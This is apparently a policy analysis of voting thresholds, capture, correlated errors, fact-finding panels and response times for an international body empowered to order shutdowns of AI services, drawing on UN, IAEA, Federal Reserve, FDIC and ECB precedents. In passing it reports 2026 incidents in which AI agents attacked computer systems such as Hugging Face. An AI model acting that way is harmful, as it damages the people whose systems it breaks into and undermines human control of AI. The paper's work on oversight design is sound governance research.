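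Powerful states also buy votes they don't need, as insurance and because near-unanimity makes a decision look more legitimate. By one standard index of voting power, which Kuziemko and Werker cite, each elected member of the UN Security Council has less than 0.2% of the power, while each permanent member has 19.6%. In a nine-member shutdown body with equal votes and no vetoes, each member would have 11%. If outsiders pay for Council votes that rarely decide anything, they would have more reason to pay for votes in the shutdown body.

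### The IAEA and the shipping vote

The evidence from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, is weaker. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* examines which countries received technical aid, such as training and medical equipment, from the agency between 2004 and 2012. A seat on the agency's 35-member Board of Governors brought no general advantage, but it raised the chance of receiving aid by about ten percentage points for states that voted very differently from the United States at the UN. This fits the idea that donors reward the members who are hardest to persuade.

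Other explanations are possible. The Board itself approves the aid, so its members may be helping themselves. The data also don't show whether a country without aid was turned down by the IAEA or never applied. The sums are small, averaging about $400,000 per country per year, and the study did not look at how Board members voted. The study gives a drafter little reason to think that anyone buys votes on nuclear inspections, even though the agency is otherwise the closest model for an AI body.

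Governments can also use threats, as they did at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. In April 2025 it voted 63 to 16 for a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. Before the vote on final adoption that October, three US cabinet members listed penalties for countries that supported the plan, including closing American ports to their ships, extra visa restrictions and penalties in government contracts, according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. The meeting instead voted to adjourn for a year, by just a handful of votes according to PortCalls' *Shipping emissions pact fails to get approval, talks to resume next year*. The member states put off the decision again on 4 December 2026, according to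 World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

Nobody knows how many votes the threats changed. Some delegations had their own worries about cost, and the October vote was on postponing the plan, which a supporter could accept more easily than rejecting it. But the case resembles an AI shutdown more closely than the Council studies do, because a powerful state was trying to stop a measure that would have hurt its industries. A shutdown order against an American company could bring the same pressure.

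A captor that is a member adds its own vote to those it controls. If a large member state can rely on two dependent governments, the body should plan for c = 3. If two other members are also unreachable, 4 of 9 is the only workable threshold. Drafters should also allow for a captured vote that no government knows about, for instance after someone steals a member's signing key.

### Honest members who make the same mistake

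Members can also make the same mistake without any corruption. Allied governments often share intelligence, and several members might vote based on one report that none of them has checked. They might all rely on the provider's account of an incident, which may come days late, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. Officials in different countries might also ask the same AI model to assess the evidence, possibly the very model they are deciding whether to stop.

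Statisticians measure this overlap with the correlation between votes, r, which is 0 if members' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always vote alike. It has to be measured separately among real emergencies and among quiet cases, because competent members will agree most of the time simply by being right. If every pair of members has the same correlation, the effective number of independent votes is

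n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If every pair of votes has correlation r, the average of n votes varies by chance as much as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Nine votes with r = 0.5 therefore count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent votes, and even r = 0.1 reduces nine votes to five. This effective number can never exceed 1/r, so adding members helps very little when the correlation is high. With r = 0.5, a hundred governments would still count as fewer than two independent votes.

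Raising the threshold doesn't prevent false shutdowns when all members rely on the same misleading source. Suppose that in half of all cases the nine members rely on a single source and vote identically, with the accuracy of one member, and that in the other half they judge independently. The correlation between their votes is then 0.5. If a shutdown requires five votes, the body orders one in 5% of cases without an emergency and misses 11% of emergencies. If it requires all nine, the false shutdown rate is still 5%, because one source can mislead every member, and the body misses 53% of emergencies.

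The formula also doesn't show which members vote together. Suppose five of the nine were the Five Eyes intelligence allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) and always reached the same view from shared intelligence. Under a 5-of-9 threshold, those five could order a shutdown alone, and the other four could not order one without them. The error rates would then be those of a single member, 10% for false shutdowns and 20% for missed emergencies.

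### Making votes more independent

The treaty could require at least two of the five yes votes to come from outside any group that shares intelligence. In the example of the five-member alliance, this rule reduces false shutdowns from 10% to 0.5% of quiet cases, while missed emergencies rise only from 20% to 22%. These groups are hard to define, however. Intelligence services often conceal where a report came from, so members may not know that they share a source, and states outside an alliance may have bought the same commercial data.

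Separate evidence is even better, but few governments can produce it, since many have no equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. Even governments that can produce it rely on the provider for its internal records. The victims of an attack are a useful second source, as Hugging Face would have been in July. Members who consult AI models should use different ones, but this helps only partly because the models in Li and Hai's test tended to make the same mistakes.

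The usual remedy for capture is a conflict-of-interest rule. Members could have to declare aid, loans and contracts that link them to the provider or its home state, and abstain if the link is too strong. The threshold would be lowered to account for abstentions. However, the Security Council's duty to abstain has mostly lapsed, and disclosure would miss much of the influence on members. Dreher and colleagues found in the 2021 study that the United States rewarded its allies directly but rewarded less friendly governments through the IMF and the World Bank, where the public has more trouble seeing who is responsible. A threat to close ports would not appear in any declaration either. If the rule were strict enough to catch every state that depends on American trade or technology, hardly any members could vote.

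Secret ballots make vote buying harder, because a buyer who cannot see a vote doesn't know whether to pay for it. The Security Council votes openly, so the United States could tell which members always supported it and which had disagreed once. But secrecy is hard to keep in a body of nine. A unanimous result reveals every vote, so the body would have to announce only whether the order had passed. Even then, a buyer could pay a member to stay away, since others can see who is absent, or promise every member a reward if the order fails.

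Secret ballots would also prevent citizens from judging their own government's vote. A British hospital that lost its AI service, for example, would not know whether Britain had supported the order. One compromise is to keep votes sealed until the ballot closes, so that members can't copy each other, and to publish them some years later. A threatened government would still have to consider the consequences of publication, but by then the officials who made the threat may have left office.

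## Separating the technical finding from the decision to act

If all nine members rely on one government's report, their votes are worth little more than that government's own. A treaty could reduce this risk by having independent inspectors establish what happened before the members vote on what to do. The IAEA has such a procedure for countries suspected of misusing nuclear material, and each decision has taken months or years.

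### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Most countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which lets inspectors check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a breach of the agreement to the Director General, who must pass the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds the country in "non-compliance", it must call on the country to fix the breach, and must report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance, but only the Security Council can order all countries to impose sanctions.

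Each Board member has one vote. The quorum is two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members. Most decisions, including findings of non-compliance, need a simple majority of those present and voting, and a tied vote fails. Under IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, two-thirds of those voting must agree on a few other matters, such as:

- the budget;
- the appointment of the Director General;
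- changing or suspending the rules;
- reopening a proposal within four months of a decision on it.

Members who abstain count as not voting, so the number of yes votes needed for a finding depends on how many abstain. With all 35 members voting, a finding takes 18 yes votes. If 12 abstain, it takes 12 yes votes.

The IAEA's Statute does not define non-compliance or set a deadline for reporting it. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) lists six countries that the Board had reported for non-compliance by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea and Egypt also failed to declare nuclear material, but the Board never formally found either in non-compliance. Goldschmidt, who used to run the IAEA's inspections, thinks it should have done so in both cases, and he attributes the leniency towards South Korea at least partly to politics (*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, 2009).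 A treaty on AI shutdowns could avoid some of this inconsistency by listing the facts that inspectors must establish. The four kinds of incident in the AI Kill Switch Act would be a starting point.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992, and IAEA inspectors began visiting in June. They sampled its plutonium and the waste left over from making it, and the two did not match. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the samples suggested that it had done so several times and had plutonium it had not declared. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The IAEA also received satellite pictures from a third party that showed what looked like two hidden waste stores.

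On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, and reported it to the Council in the same resolution. *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker, 1993) reports that China and Libya voted against. The Board acted 51 days after the inspection request and about nine months after the first discrepancies.

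The vote sent the matter to the Security Council but did not get inspectors into the two sites. On 11 May the Council adopted a resolution that urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty but imposed no sanctions (UN Security Council, 1993). North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June after talks with the United States, then left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that critics who call the case a failure overlook the value of having detected the programme. For a shutdown body, though, detecting an emergency without stopping it would be a failure.

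### Iran, 2005 and 2006

The first allegations that Iran was seeking a nuclear weapons capability came in August 2002, according to Nakamura, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms control group. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities. The Board did not report Iran to the Council. According to Goldschmidt, this was mainly because Iran had just agreed to suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections. France, Germany and Britain had negotiated the deal and let Iran understand that they would not seek a referral if it complied.

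The agreement did not last. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005). It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council until 4 February 2006, when it voted to do so by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, about three and a half years after the first allegations.

Russia and China abstained in September but voted yes in February. The Arms Control Association reported that they had agreed at a meeting on 30 January to vote yes, after reaching a compromise. Either could have vetoed Council action, so the four-month wait made a Council decision much more likely. The Council went on to order Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that a 2015 deal suspended the sanctions and that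 they returned in 2025.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The third case concerned nuclear material at undeclared Iranian sites, which the IAEA had been asking about since 2019. The Director General sent members a long report on 31 May 2025, and the Board voted twelve days later, on 12 June. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. Nineteen members voted yes, three voted no and eleven abstained, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*. DW reported that the other two members did not vote.

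Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for an existing one. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in before the twelve-day war ended. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The agency calculated before the war that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors have not been able to determine what happened to it, according to Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

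The IAEA Board had again put off its report on Iran to the UN Security Council. In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the resolution explained that members wanted to give Iran time to change course, and that they postponed the report through four more meetings. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that a further resolution in November 2025 prompted Iran to cancel an agreement on how inspections at the bombed sites would resume.

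On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The vote came 454 days after the finding and more than six months into a second war. Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American draft in the Council to extend the monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The draft was not a response to the Board's report, but the veto suggests the report is likely to achieve little there.

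### Independent evidence and slow votes

| Case | First evidence or concern | Finding of non-compliance (yes–no–abstain) | Report to the Security Council (yes–no–abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | summer 1992 | 1 April 1993 (28–2–4) | same vote |
| Iran, first case | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5) |
| Iran, second case | 2019 | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8) |

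The inspectors' work is the strongest part of this design. In North Korea they began with samples they had taken themselves, so a Board member that distrusted American intelligence had other evidence to consider. The satellite pictures came from outside, but the IAEA could compare them with its own results before relying on them. Nothing comparable existed in June 2026, when the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence and the government's allies had no finding to read.

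Most of the delay came after the inspectors had reported. The IAEA Board acted on the report of May 2025 within twelve days, but took another fifteen months to pass its finding to the UN Security Council. Governments used the time to negotiate. That is reasonable when a weapon takes years to build, but it would be disastrous if AI agents were breaking into computer systems. Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* concludes that none of the cases followed the process in the Statute, and favours statecraft over a rigid formula. Goldschmidt, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), argued instead that the IAEA must refer non-compliance to the Council without undue delay. His advice suits an AI emergency better because there would be little time to negotiate.

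If findings and reports had needed yes votes from two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24, abstentions would have blocked all of these decisions except those of April 1993 and February 2006. The Board's rule lets doubtful governments abstain without blocking a decision, which is useful when they do not want to offend either side. But a finding backed by 19 of 35 governments carries less weight than one backed by 28.

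A shutdown body could avoid most of these votes by leaving the facts to a technical panel. The IAEA's inspectors report what they found, but the Board, which consists of governments, decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. In an AI emergency, the panel could make the finding itself under a published standard, and the members would vote once, on the shutdown.

### When a finding becomes a justification for force

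Because the bombing began a day after the vote of 12 June 2025, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the ground for it. Iran's ambassador made a similar complaint after the vote in September 2026, calling the resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's independence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The criticism is that a few governments can assemble a majority for a finding, and one of them, or an ally, can then present it as international approval for an attack that the Council never authorised. The Board's low threshold makes such a majority easier to assemble.

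There is good evidence against the charge that the vote caused Israel's attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations for it the previous November. The resolution supported a diplomatic solution and authorised no action. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Governments can also go to war without a finding. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States and its allies invaded within two weeks.

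The Iraq case also shows the value of independent inspectors, who denied the invaders a claim that many people would otherwise have believed. But the reply does not fully answer the criticism. Even if the 2025 vote did not cause the attack, it gave the attackers a respectable argument, and Grossi's more careful account of the evidence reached the public only after the bombing began.

A finding about AI could also serve as a pretext for force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a state with credible evidence of a dangerous AI project sabotage or bomb it, and an official panel's finding would be an obvious choice of evidence. The panel should therefore state what it has not established as prominently as what it has, and a finding should lapse within days unless the panel renews it. The treaty should also rule out using a finding to justify force. These measures would not stop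 a determined government, but they would make the pretext easier to challenge.

### Who could establish the facts of an AI emergency

No international body currently has the job of investigating AI emergencies. Three existing groups have some of the necessary skills or access.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The members serve as individuals and summarise existing research in an annual report that does not prescribe policy. They have no inspectors and no right to see a company's records. They could help define in advance what counts as an emergency, but they are not set up to investigate one quickly.

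National AI safety and security institutes are better equipped because they have technical staff who test leading models. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan but not China, formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network helps the institutes agree on testing methods but has no authority over companies. The institutes mostly rely on voluntary access from developers, although the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has legal powers over providers in the EU's market.

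Some writers want to give the institutes more power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let a network of institutes pause development of a model with unacceptable risks. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagines the network growing into an International AI Agency that would monitor compliance and audit data centres. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

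Even with more power, the institutes would have two weaknesses as fact-finders. First, they belong to governments, and the American one is part of the Commerce Department, which gave the June 2026 order. Second, their main skill is testing what a model can do, but in an emergency the question is what it is doing now. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A finding would need the provider's logs and the victims' records as well as test results.

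Outside evaluators who work inside the companies are closest to that evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Their evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators resemble resident inspectors, but they are there with the companies' consent. They cannot stop a service, and their agreements do not make them inspectors for any group of governments.

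A workable arrangement might combine the last two groups. The treaty would give a standing panel from several institutes a legal right to the provider's logs. Embedded evaluators would be required to alert the panel and would be legally protected if the company objected. Because the institutes answer to governments, at least one of the panel's investigators should come from a country that neither hosts the provider nor belongs to the host's intelligence alliance.

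The drafter also has to decide how sure the panel must be. The IAEA does not have to prove that a country is building a weapon. According to Carlson, its Board can act if the agency, after considering all the facts, cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. An AI panel could similarly report that a provider had refused access or could not account for its agents. This would stop a provider from escaping a finding by withholding its logs, but it would also produce more false alarms, because a company having a genuine technical failure may be unable to explain what went wrong.

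### How a finding changes the threshold

A finding raises q, the probability before the vote that the emergency is real. Suppose, with invented figures like the others in the nine-member example, that the panel confirms 90% of real emergencies and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. A finding then multiplies the odds of an emergency by 0.9/0.05, or 18. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they rise to 18 to 99, which raises q from 1% to about 15%. If the panel investigates and confirms nothing, the odds fall by a factor of about 9.5, and q falls to about 0.1%.

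When a missed emergency does ten times as much harm as a false shutdown, the best threshold without a panel is 5 of 9 votes. With a panel, the best threshold falls to 4 of 9 if the panel confirms the emergency and rises to 6 of 9 if it does not. The treaty could therefore either forbid a shutdown without the panel's confirmation or allow one with 6 votes.

| Rule | False shutdown | Missed emergency |
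|---|---|---|
| No panel, 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |
| Finding required, then 4 of 9 | 0.04% | 10% |
| 4 of 9 with a finding, 6 of 9 without | 0.05% | 1.1% |

Making the finding compulsory is the worst of the three rules in this example. It halves the false shutdowns but in effect gives the panel a veto, so the body misses every emergency that the panel misses. The expected harm is nearly four times as high as with no panel. Using two thresholds cuts the expected harm by more than 40% compared with no panel, because the members can still overrule a mistaken panel.

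Using two thresholds also reduces the errors that captured members can cause, as long as the panel itself is not captured. If two captured members always vote yes, the rate of false shutdowns is about 1%, compared with 2.6% under a plain 5-of-9 rule. If they always withhold their votes, the body misses about 7% of emergencies, compared with 15% under the plain rule.

These gains depend on the panel's accuracy and on members having evidence of their own. If all nine simply follow the panel, the body repeats the panel's errors, ordering shutdowns in 5% of quiet cases and missing 10% of emergencies. Lowering the threshold after a finding would then count the same evidence twice. If the panel's false-alarm rate were 20% instead of 5%, for example because it treated every refusal of access as a finding, a finding would multiply the odds of an emergency by only 4.5 and be worth about 0.4 of a vote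 instead of 0.8.

The two thresholds also reduce the delay caused by waiting for the panel. Members could vote as soon as someone raised the alarm, with the 6-of-9 threshold in force until the panel reported. If five had voted yes by the time the panel confirmed the emergency, the order would take effect at once, without another vote.

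## Voting within hours and with members missing

The IAEA's Board took months or years to make its decisions, but central banks have sometimes had a single night to decide whether to lend billions to a failing firm. Their rules cover voters who are travelling or unreachable.

### Five votes out of seven

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a seven-seat Board of Governors. It normally lends only to banks, but since 1932 section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act has let it lend more widely in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Federal Reserve Board's *Section 13. Powers of Federal Reserve Banks* requires at least five governors to approve such lending, even when seats are empty. With two vacancies, all five remaining governors must agree, so one who can't be reached can block a loan. Another American emergency rule, for guaranteeing bank debts, avoids this by requiring two-thirds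 of the members "then serving" (U.S. Code).

In 2002, the year after the 11 September attacks, Congress added two exceptions to the five-vote rule, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Enumerated powers*. If fewer than five governors are in office, all of them must agree. If some governors are out of reach, the rest can approve a loan unanimously, as long as at least two are available. They must also find, in writing, that:

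- the circumstances are unusual and exigent, and the borrower cannot get credit elsewhere;
- the loan is necessary to prevent or limit serious harm to the economy or the financial system;
- nobody has managed to contact the missing governors by any available means;
- the decision cannot wait until someone does.

The Board must be able to demand repayment of such a loan at any time. The absent governors and the chairs of two congressional committees receive the findings as soon as practicable.

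The Board also needs a quorum, which the Federal Reserve Board's *Rules Regarding Delegation of Authority* (2017) set at four governors, or a majority of those in office in an emergency, excluding anyone who must recuse themselves from the matter. Under the eCFR's *Functions delegated to Board members or staff*, the Chair alone decides whether there is an emergency, or the Vice Chair if the Chair is unavailable. The Chair can also name three governors to act when there is no quorum. Neither the smaller emergency quorum nor this delegation changes the number of votes needed for an emergency loan, and the three governors cannot decide anything for which a statute requires more than three votes.

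### The Bear Stearns loan

On the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008, Bear Stearns, a large investment bank, was about to run out of cash and expected to file for bankruptcy the next morning. The Federal Reserve had five governors at the time, and one of them, Frederic Mishkin, was in Finland. Most of the times below come from a Yale case study, the New Bagehot Project's *United States*. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2018) quotes the minutes on Mishkin's journey. The World Socialist Web Site (2008) reported on the same minutes, and the meeting time in those minutes is 9:15. All times are US Eastern.

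| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 13 March, evening | Bear Stearns warns the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve's regional bank in New York. |
| Friday 14 March, 6:20 am | Mishkin sets off from Helsinki and is out of contact until 5 pm. |
| About 7:30 am | The New York Fed and JPMorgan complete the loan documents. |
| Just before 9:00 am | JPMorgan, which will pass the money on, announces the loan. |
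| 9:15 am | The Board meets, and all four available governors vote yes. |
| 6:30 pm | Officials tell Bear Stearns that the loan will last only until Monday. |
| Sunday 16 March, 3:45 pm | All five governors approve a loan of up to $30 billion to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns. |
| Monday 17 March | Bear Stearns repays the first loan, $12.9 billion, with interest. |

On the Sunday, Mishkin and another governor voted by telephone, according to the *Minutes of the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2008). The findings in the minutes closely follow the conditions of the 2002 exception, which is a statute. This counts against the argument in *Rewarding Bad Behavior* that four votes were not enough because the Board's fallback rule was not based on a particular statute.

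The order of events on Friday is more troubling. JPMorgan had announced the loan by the time the Board met, so the governors were formally approving a loan the markets already knew about. They had probably agreed informally beforehand, but a no vote at 9:15 would have caused a panic. Mishkin did not leave Helsinki until 6:20 am. *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (Geithner 2008) describes a conference call with Board representatives on Thursday evening, so the Board might have been able to reach Mishkin by phone for a vote later that night. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to exclude him, and he voted for the larger loan two days later. But a chair who expected a member to vote no could deliberately schedule a vote for when that member was unavailable.

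Lawyers at the New York Fed had meanwhile prepared a loan that might not have needed five votes. JPMorgan, as a bank, could borrow in the ordinary way and pass the money to Bear Stearns. The idea came from the Doomsday Book, the New York Fed's emergency manual, which included it partly because five governors could be hard to assemble. The Board decided that section 13(3) applied anyway, because all the collateral belonged to Bear Stearns and JPMorgan took none of the risk. If a shutdown body sets a threshold that it cannot reach in time, officials will look for similar ways to act without a vote.

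The length of the loan also caused confusion. The Board had authorised up to 28 days, but the New York Fed had written an overnight loan. Executives at Bear Stearns thought they had four weeks, and officials corrected them that evening. A hurried shutdown order could likewise leave hospitals and companies unsure when their service would return.

### What Congress changed in 2010

During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve used section 13(3) both for programmes open to many firms and to give special help to AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* describes the special help as more controversial because it went only to firms that the Federal Reserve considered too big to fail.

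The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended the Federal Reserve's power to lend to save a failing firm from bankruptcy (Federal Reserve 2015), so the governors could not approve the Bear Stearns loan today. Emergency loans must now go through programmes open to a broad class of solvent borrowers, and the Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance. The Board must tell Congress within seven days who received money, how much and why, and must send updates every 30 days.

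Congress left the threshold at five votes, but it limited what the governors could vote for and gave an outsider, the Treasury Secretary, a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) notes that the new limits did not stop the Federal Reserve from responding aggressively to the COVID-19 pandemic. This is some evidence that restricting the kinds of order a body may give slows it less than people fear. The veto is a weaker precedent, because a Treasury Secretary in a financial crisis usually wants the same thing as the Federal Reserve, whereas a government whose company faces a shutdown probably does not share the aims of the body voting on it.

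### Silicon Valley Bank: three approvals in a weekend

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the cheapest way of dealing with it, which can leave larger depositors with losses. The systemic risk exception lifts this requirement, but the FDIC's board, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury Secretary can each block its use. At least two-thirds of each board must recommend the exception in writing, and the Secretary must then agree to it after consulting the President.

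The GAO, Congress's audit office, described how the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury used the systemic risk exception in March 2023. The Federal Reserve warned the FDIC on Thursday 9 March that Silicon Valley Bank might fail, and it failed on Friday. Staff at both agencies began a joint case on Saturday. By Sunday evening all three had approved it and announced that they would protect every depositor of that bank and of Signature Bank, which had failed that day. The GAO puts the time at essentially two days.

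Voting took up very little of the weekend. The FDIC's transcript, *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023), shows that the meeting ran from 5:03 to 5:17 pm on Sunday. Two of the five members were at their first meeting, one of them by video, and nobody asked a question before the unanimous vote. The members had already read the papers, and an FDIC staff memorandum recorded that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury expected to agree. A lower threshold would have saved almost no time, because most of the weekend was spent establishing the facts and getting three institutions to agree.

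The same resolution covered First Republic Bank, which was losing deposits but did not fail until 1 May. The FDIC's *Minutes of the March 12, 2023 Special Meeting* (2023) also record that selling any of the banks required another two-thirds vote. A shutdown body could likewise vote in advance to stop a second service if rogue agents spread to it, and require a new vote before any step that would be hard to reverse.

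A January 2025 GAO review found that the rescue had probably helped prevent further instability. The Congressional Research Service is less sure that the rescue was necessary, and warns that officials with such broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers". The FDIC expects the rescue to cost it $16.7 billion.

Requiring approval from three institutions did not keep the exception within its original purpose. Officials invoked it five times in 2008 and 2009, never for a bank that the FDIC had taken over, and used it to justify two programmes open to healthy banks. All three institutions wanted the programmes, so none blocked them. Congress ended such uses in 2010.

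### The euro area: one bank lends and the others may object

European Central Bank (ECB) rules require a vote to stop emergency lending, not to start it. If a commercial bank runs short of cash, its national central bank can give it emergency liquidity assistance, a loan made at that country's risk. The ECB's Governing Council, which consists of the national central bank governors and six ECB executives, can stop the lending only by finding, with two-thirds of the votes cast, that it interferes with the euro system's tasks. The national central bank can report small loans up to two business days afterwards, but must inform the ECB before making loans above €500 million.

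In March 2013 the Council had 23 members, so an objection needed 16 votes if everyone voted, and eight members could have protected a loan. This gave little protection to Cyprus, whose second-largest bank, Laiki, depended on about €9 billion of emergency loans. On 19 March the Cypriot parliament rejected the terms of an international rescue, which included a levy on bank deposits. Two days later the ECB announced that the loans could continue only until Monday 25 March unless Cyprus had a rescue programme that would make its banks solvent. In the early hours of that Monday, the government reached a deal that closed Laiki, and large depositors there and at the Bank of Cyprus lost much of their money.

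The ECB had a legal reason for its deadline, because emergency loans are meant only for solvent banks. Still, the mere prospect of an objection pushed an elected government to decide within four days. In June 2015, after the Greek government called a referendum on its creditors' terms, the Council froze the ceiling on emergency loans to Greek banks. The banks closed the next day for three weeks.

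If a shutdown treaty let one member order a shutdown immediately and let the others object, then for as long as the order lasted, the others could demand unrelated concessions in return for leaving it in force.

### How long nine members take to reply

Suppose a secretariat asks all nine members at once, and each replies independently after six hours on average. Suppose also that the waiting times are exponentially distributed, which means that a member who has not yet replied is as likely to do so in the next hour as it was in the first. With nine members yet to reply, the first reply takes 6/9 of an hour on average, or 40 minutes. Eight members remain, so the second takes another 6/8 of an hour, and so on. The average wait for the kth reply, in hours, is

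6 × (1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/(9 − k + 1))

The second column of the table gives this wait if every member votes yes. The other columns give the chance that the body has ordered a shutdown by a certain time if each member recognises only 80% of real emergencies, as in the earlier examples.

| Threshold | Average wait if all vote yes | Order within 6 hours | Order within 12 hours | Order within 24 hours |
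|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 3.3 hours | 76% | 97% | over 99% |
| 5 of 9 | 4.5 hours | 51% | 89% | 97% |
| 6 of 9 | 6.0 hours | 27% | 71% | 89% |
| 9 of 9 | 17 hours | 0.2% | 4% | 11% |

Requiring five votes instead of four adds a little over an hour on average, but unanimity means waiting for the slowest member. If two members are unreachable, the fifth yes arrives after 6.6 hours instead of 4.5. Real reply times would also not be independent. An alarm at 3 a.m. in Europe would delay several members at once, making long waits more common than the table shows.

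The incidents of 2026 unfolded at very different speeds. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A 5-of-9 vote would have added about 5% to that time, but the attack was already over and no vote could have helped. In June, a vote that began when officials received Amazon's report would probably have ended before their letter went out. When agents do their damage within minutes, even one reply after 40 minutes is too late, so the provider or the victim has to act first.

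### Standing delegates and remote votes

The easiest way to shorten the wait is to keep delegates on call. The UN Charter requires every Security Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. If each of the nine members voting on a shutdown had a delegate on call who took half an hour to reply on average, the fifth yes would arrive after about 22 minutes.

A vote within hours is possible only if delegates can act without waiting for approval from their capitals. Governments are unlikely to give a delegate complete freedom over a foreign company's service, but they could issue standing instructions, for example to vote yes if the technical panel has confirmed an emergency and the order lasts no more than a day. Each member would also need at least one deputy delegate in another building, and preferably in another time zone.

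Remote voting is already routine, as the telephone votes of 2008 and the video meeting of 2023 show. Members can also vote in writing at different times, as the FDIC planned to do for one remaining decision on Silicon Valley Bank. The main difficulty for a shutdown body is verifying members' identities. AI can now imitate a voice or a face, so seeing a familiar minister on a video call is weak evidence that the vote is genuine.

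### Rules for missing members, and how to abuse them

Some members may still be out of reach, so the treaty has to set a threshold for those who can be reached. The table compares two rules for the nine-member body. The first copies the Federal Reserve's rule, which requires five votes if at least five members are reachable and unanimity if fewer are. The second uses the earlier formula to find the best threshold for each number of reachable members, assuming that a missed emergency does ten times as much harm as a false shutdown.

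| Members reachable | Federal Reserve rule | False shutdown | Missed emergency | Formula | False shutdown | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 votes | 0.02% | 15% | 4 votes | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 5 votes | 0.001% | 67% | 3 votes | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 3 votes | 0.1% | 49% | 2 votes | 2.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 votes | 1% | 36% | 2 votes | 1% | 36% |

The Federal Reserve's rule does badly when five members are reachable, because all five must then agree. Below five, an order becomes easier to pass as more members drop out, which gives someone who wants a shutdown a reason to leave people off the call. The formula handles absences better, but with three members reachable it allows two to act, and the earlier examples allowed for two captured members. A captor could wait until the others were asleep or travelling, or cut their communications.

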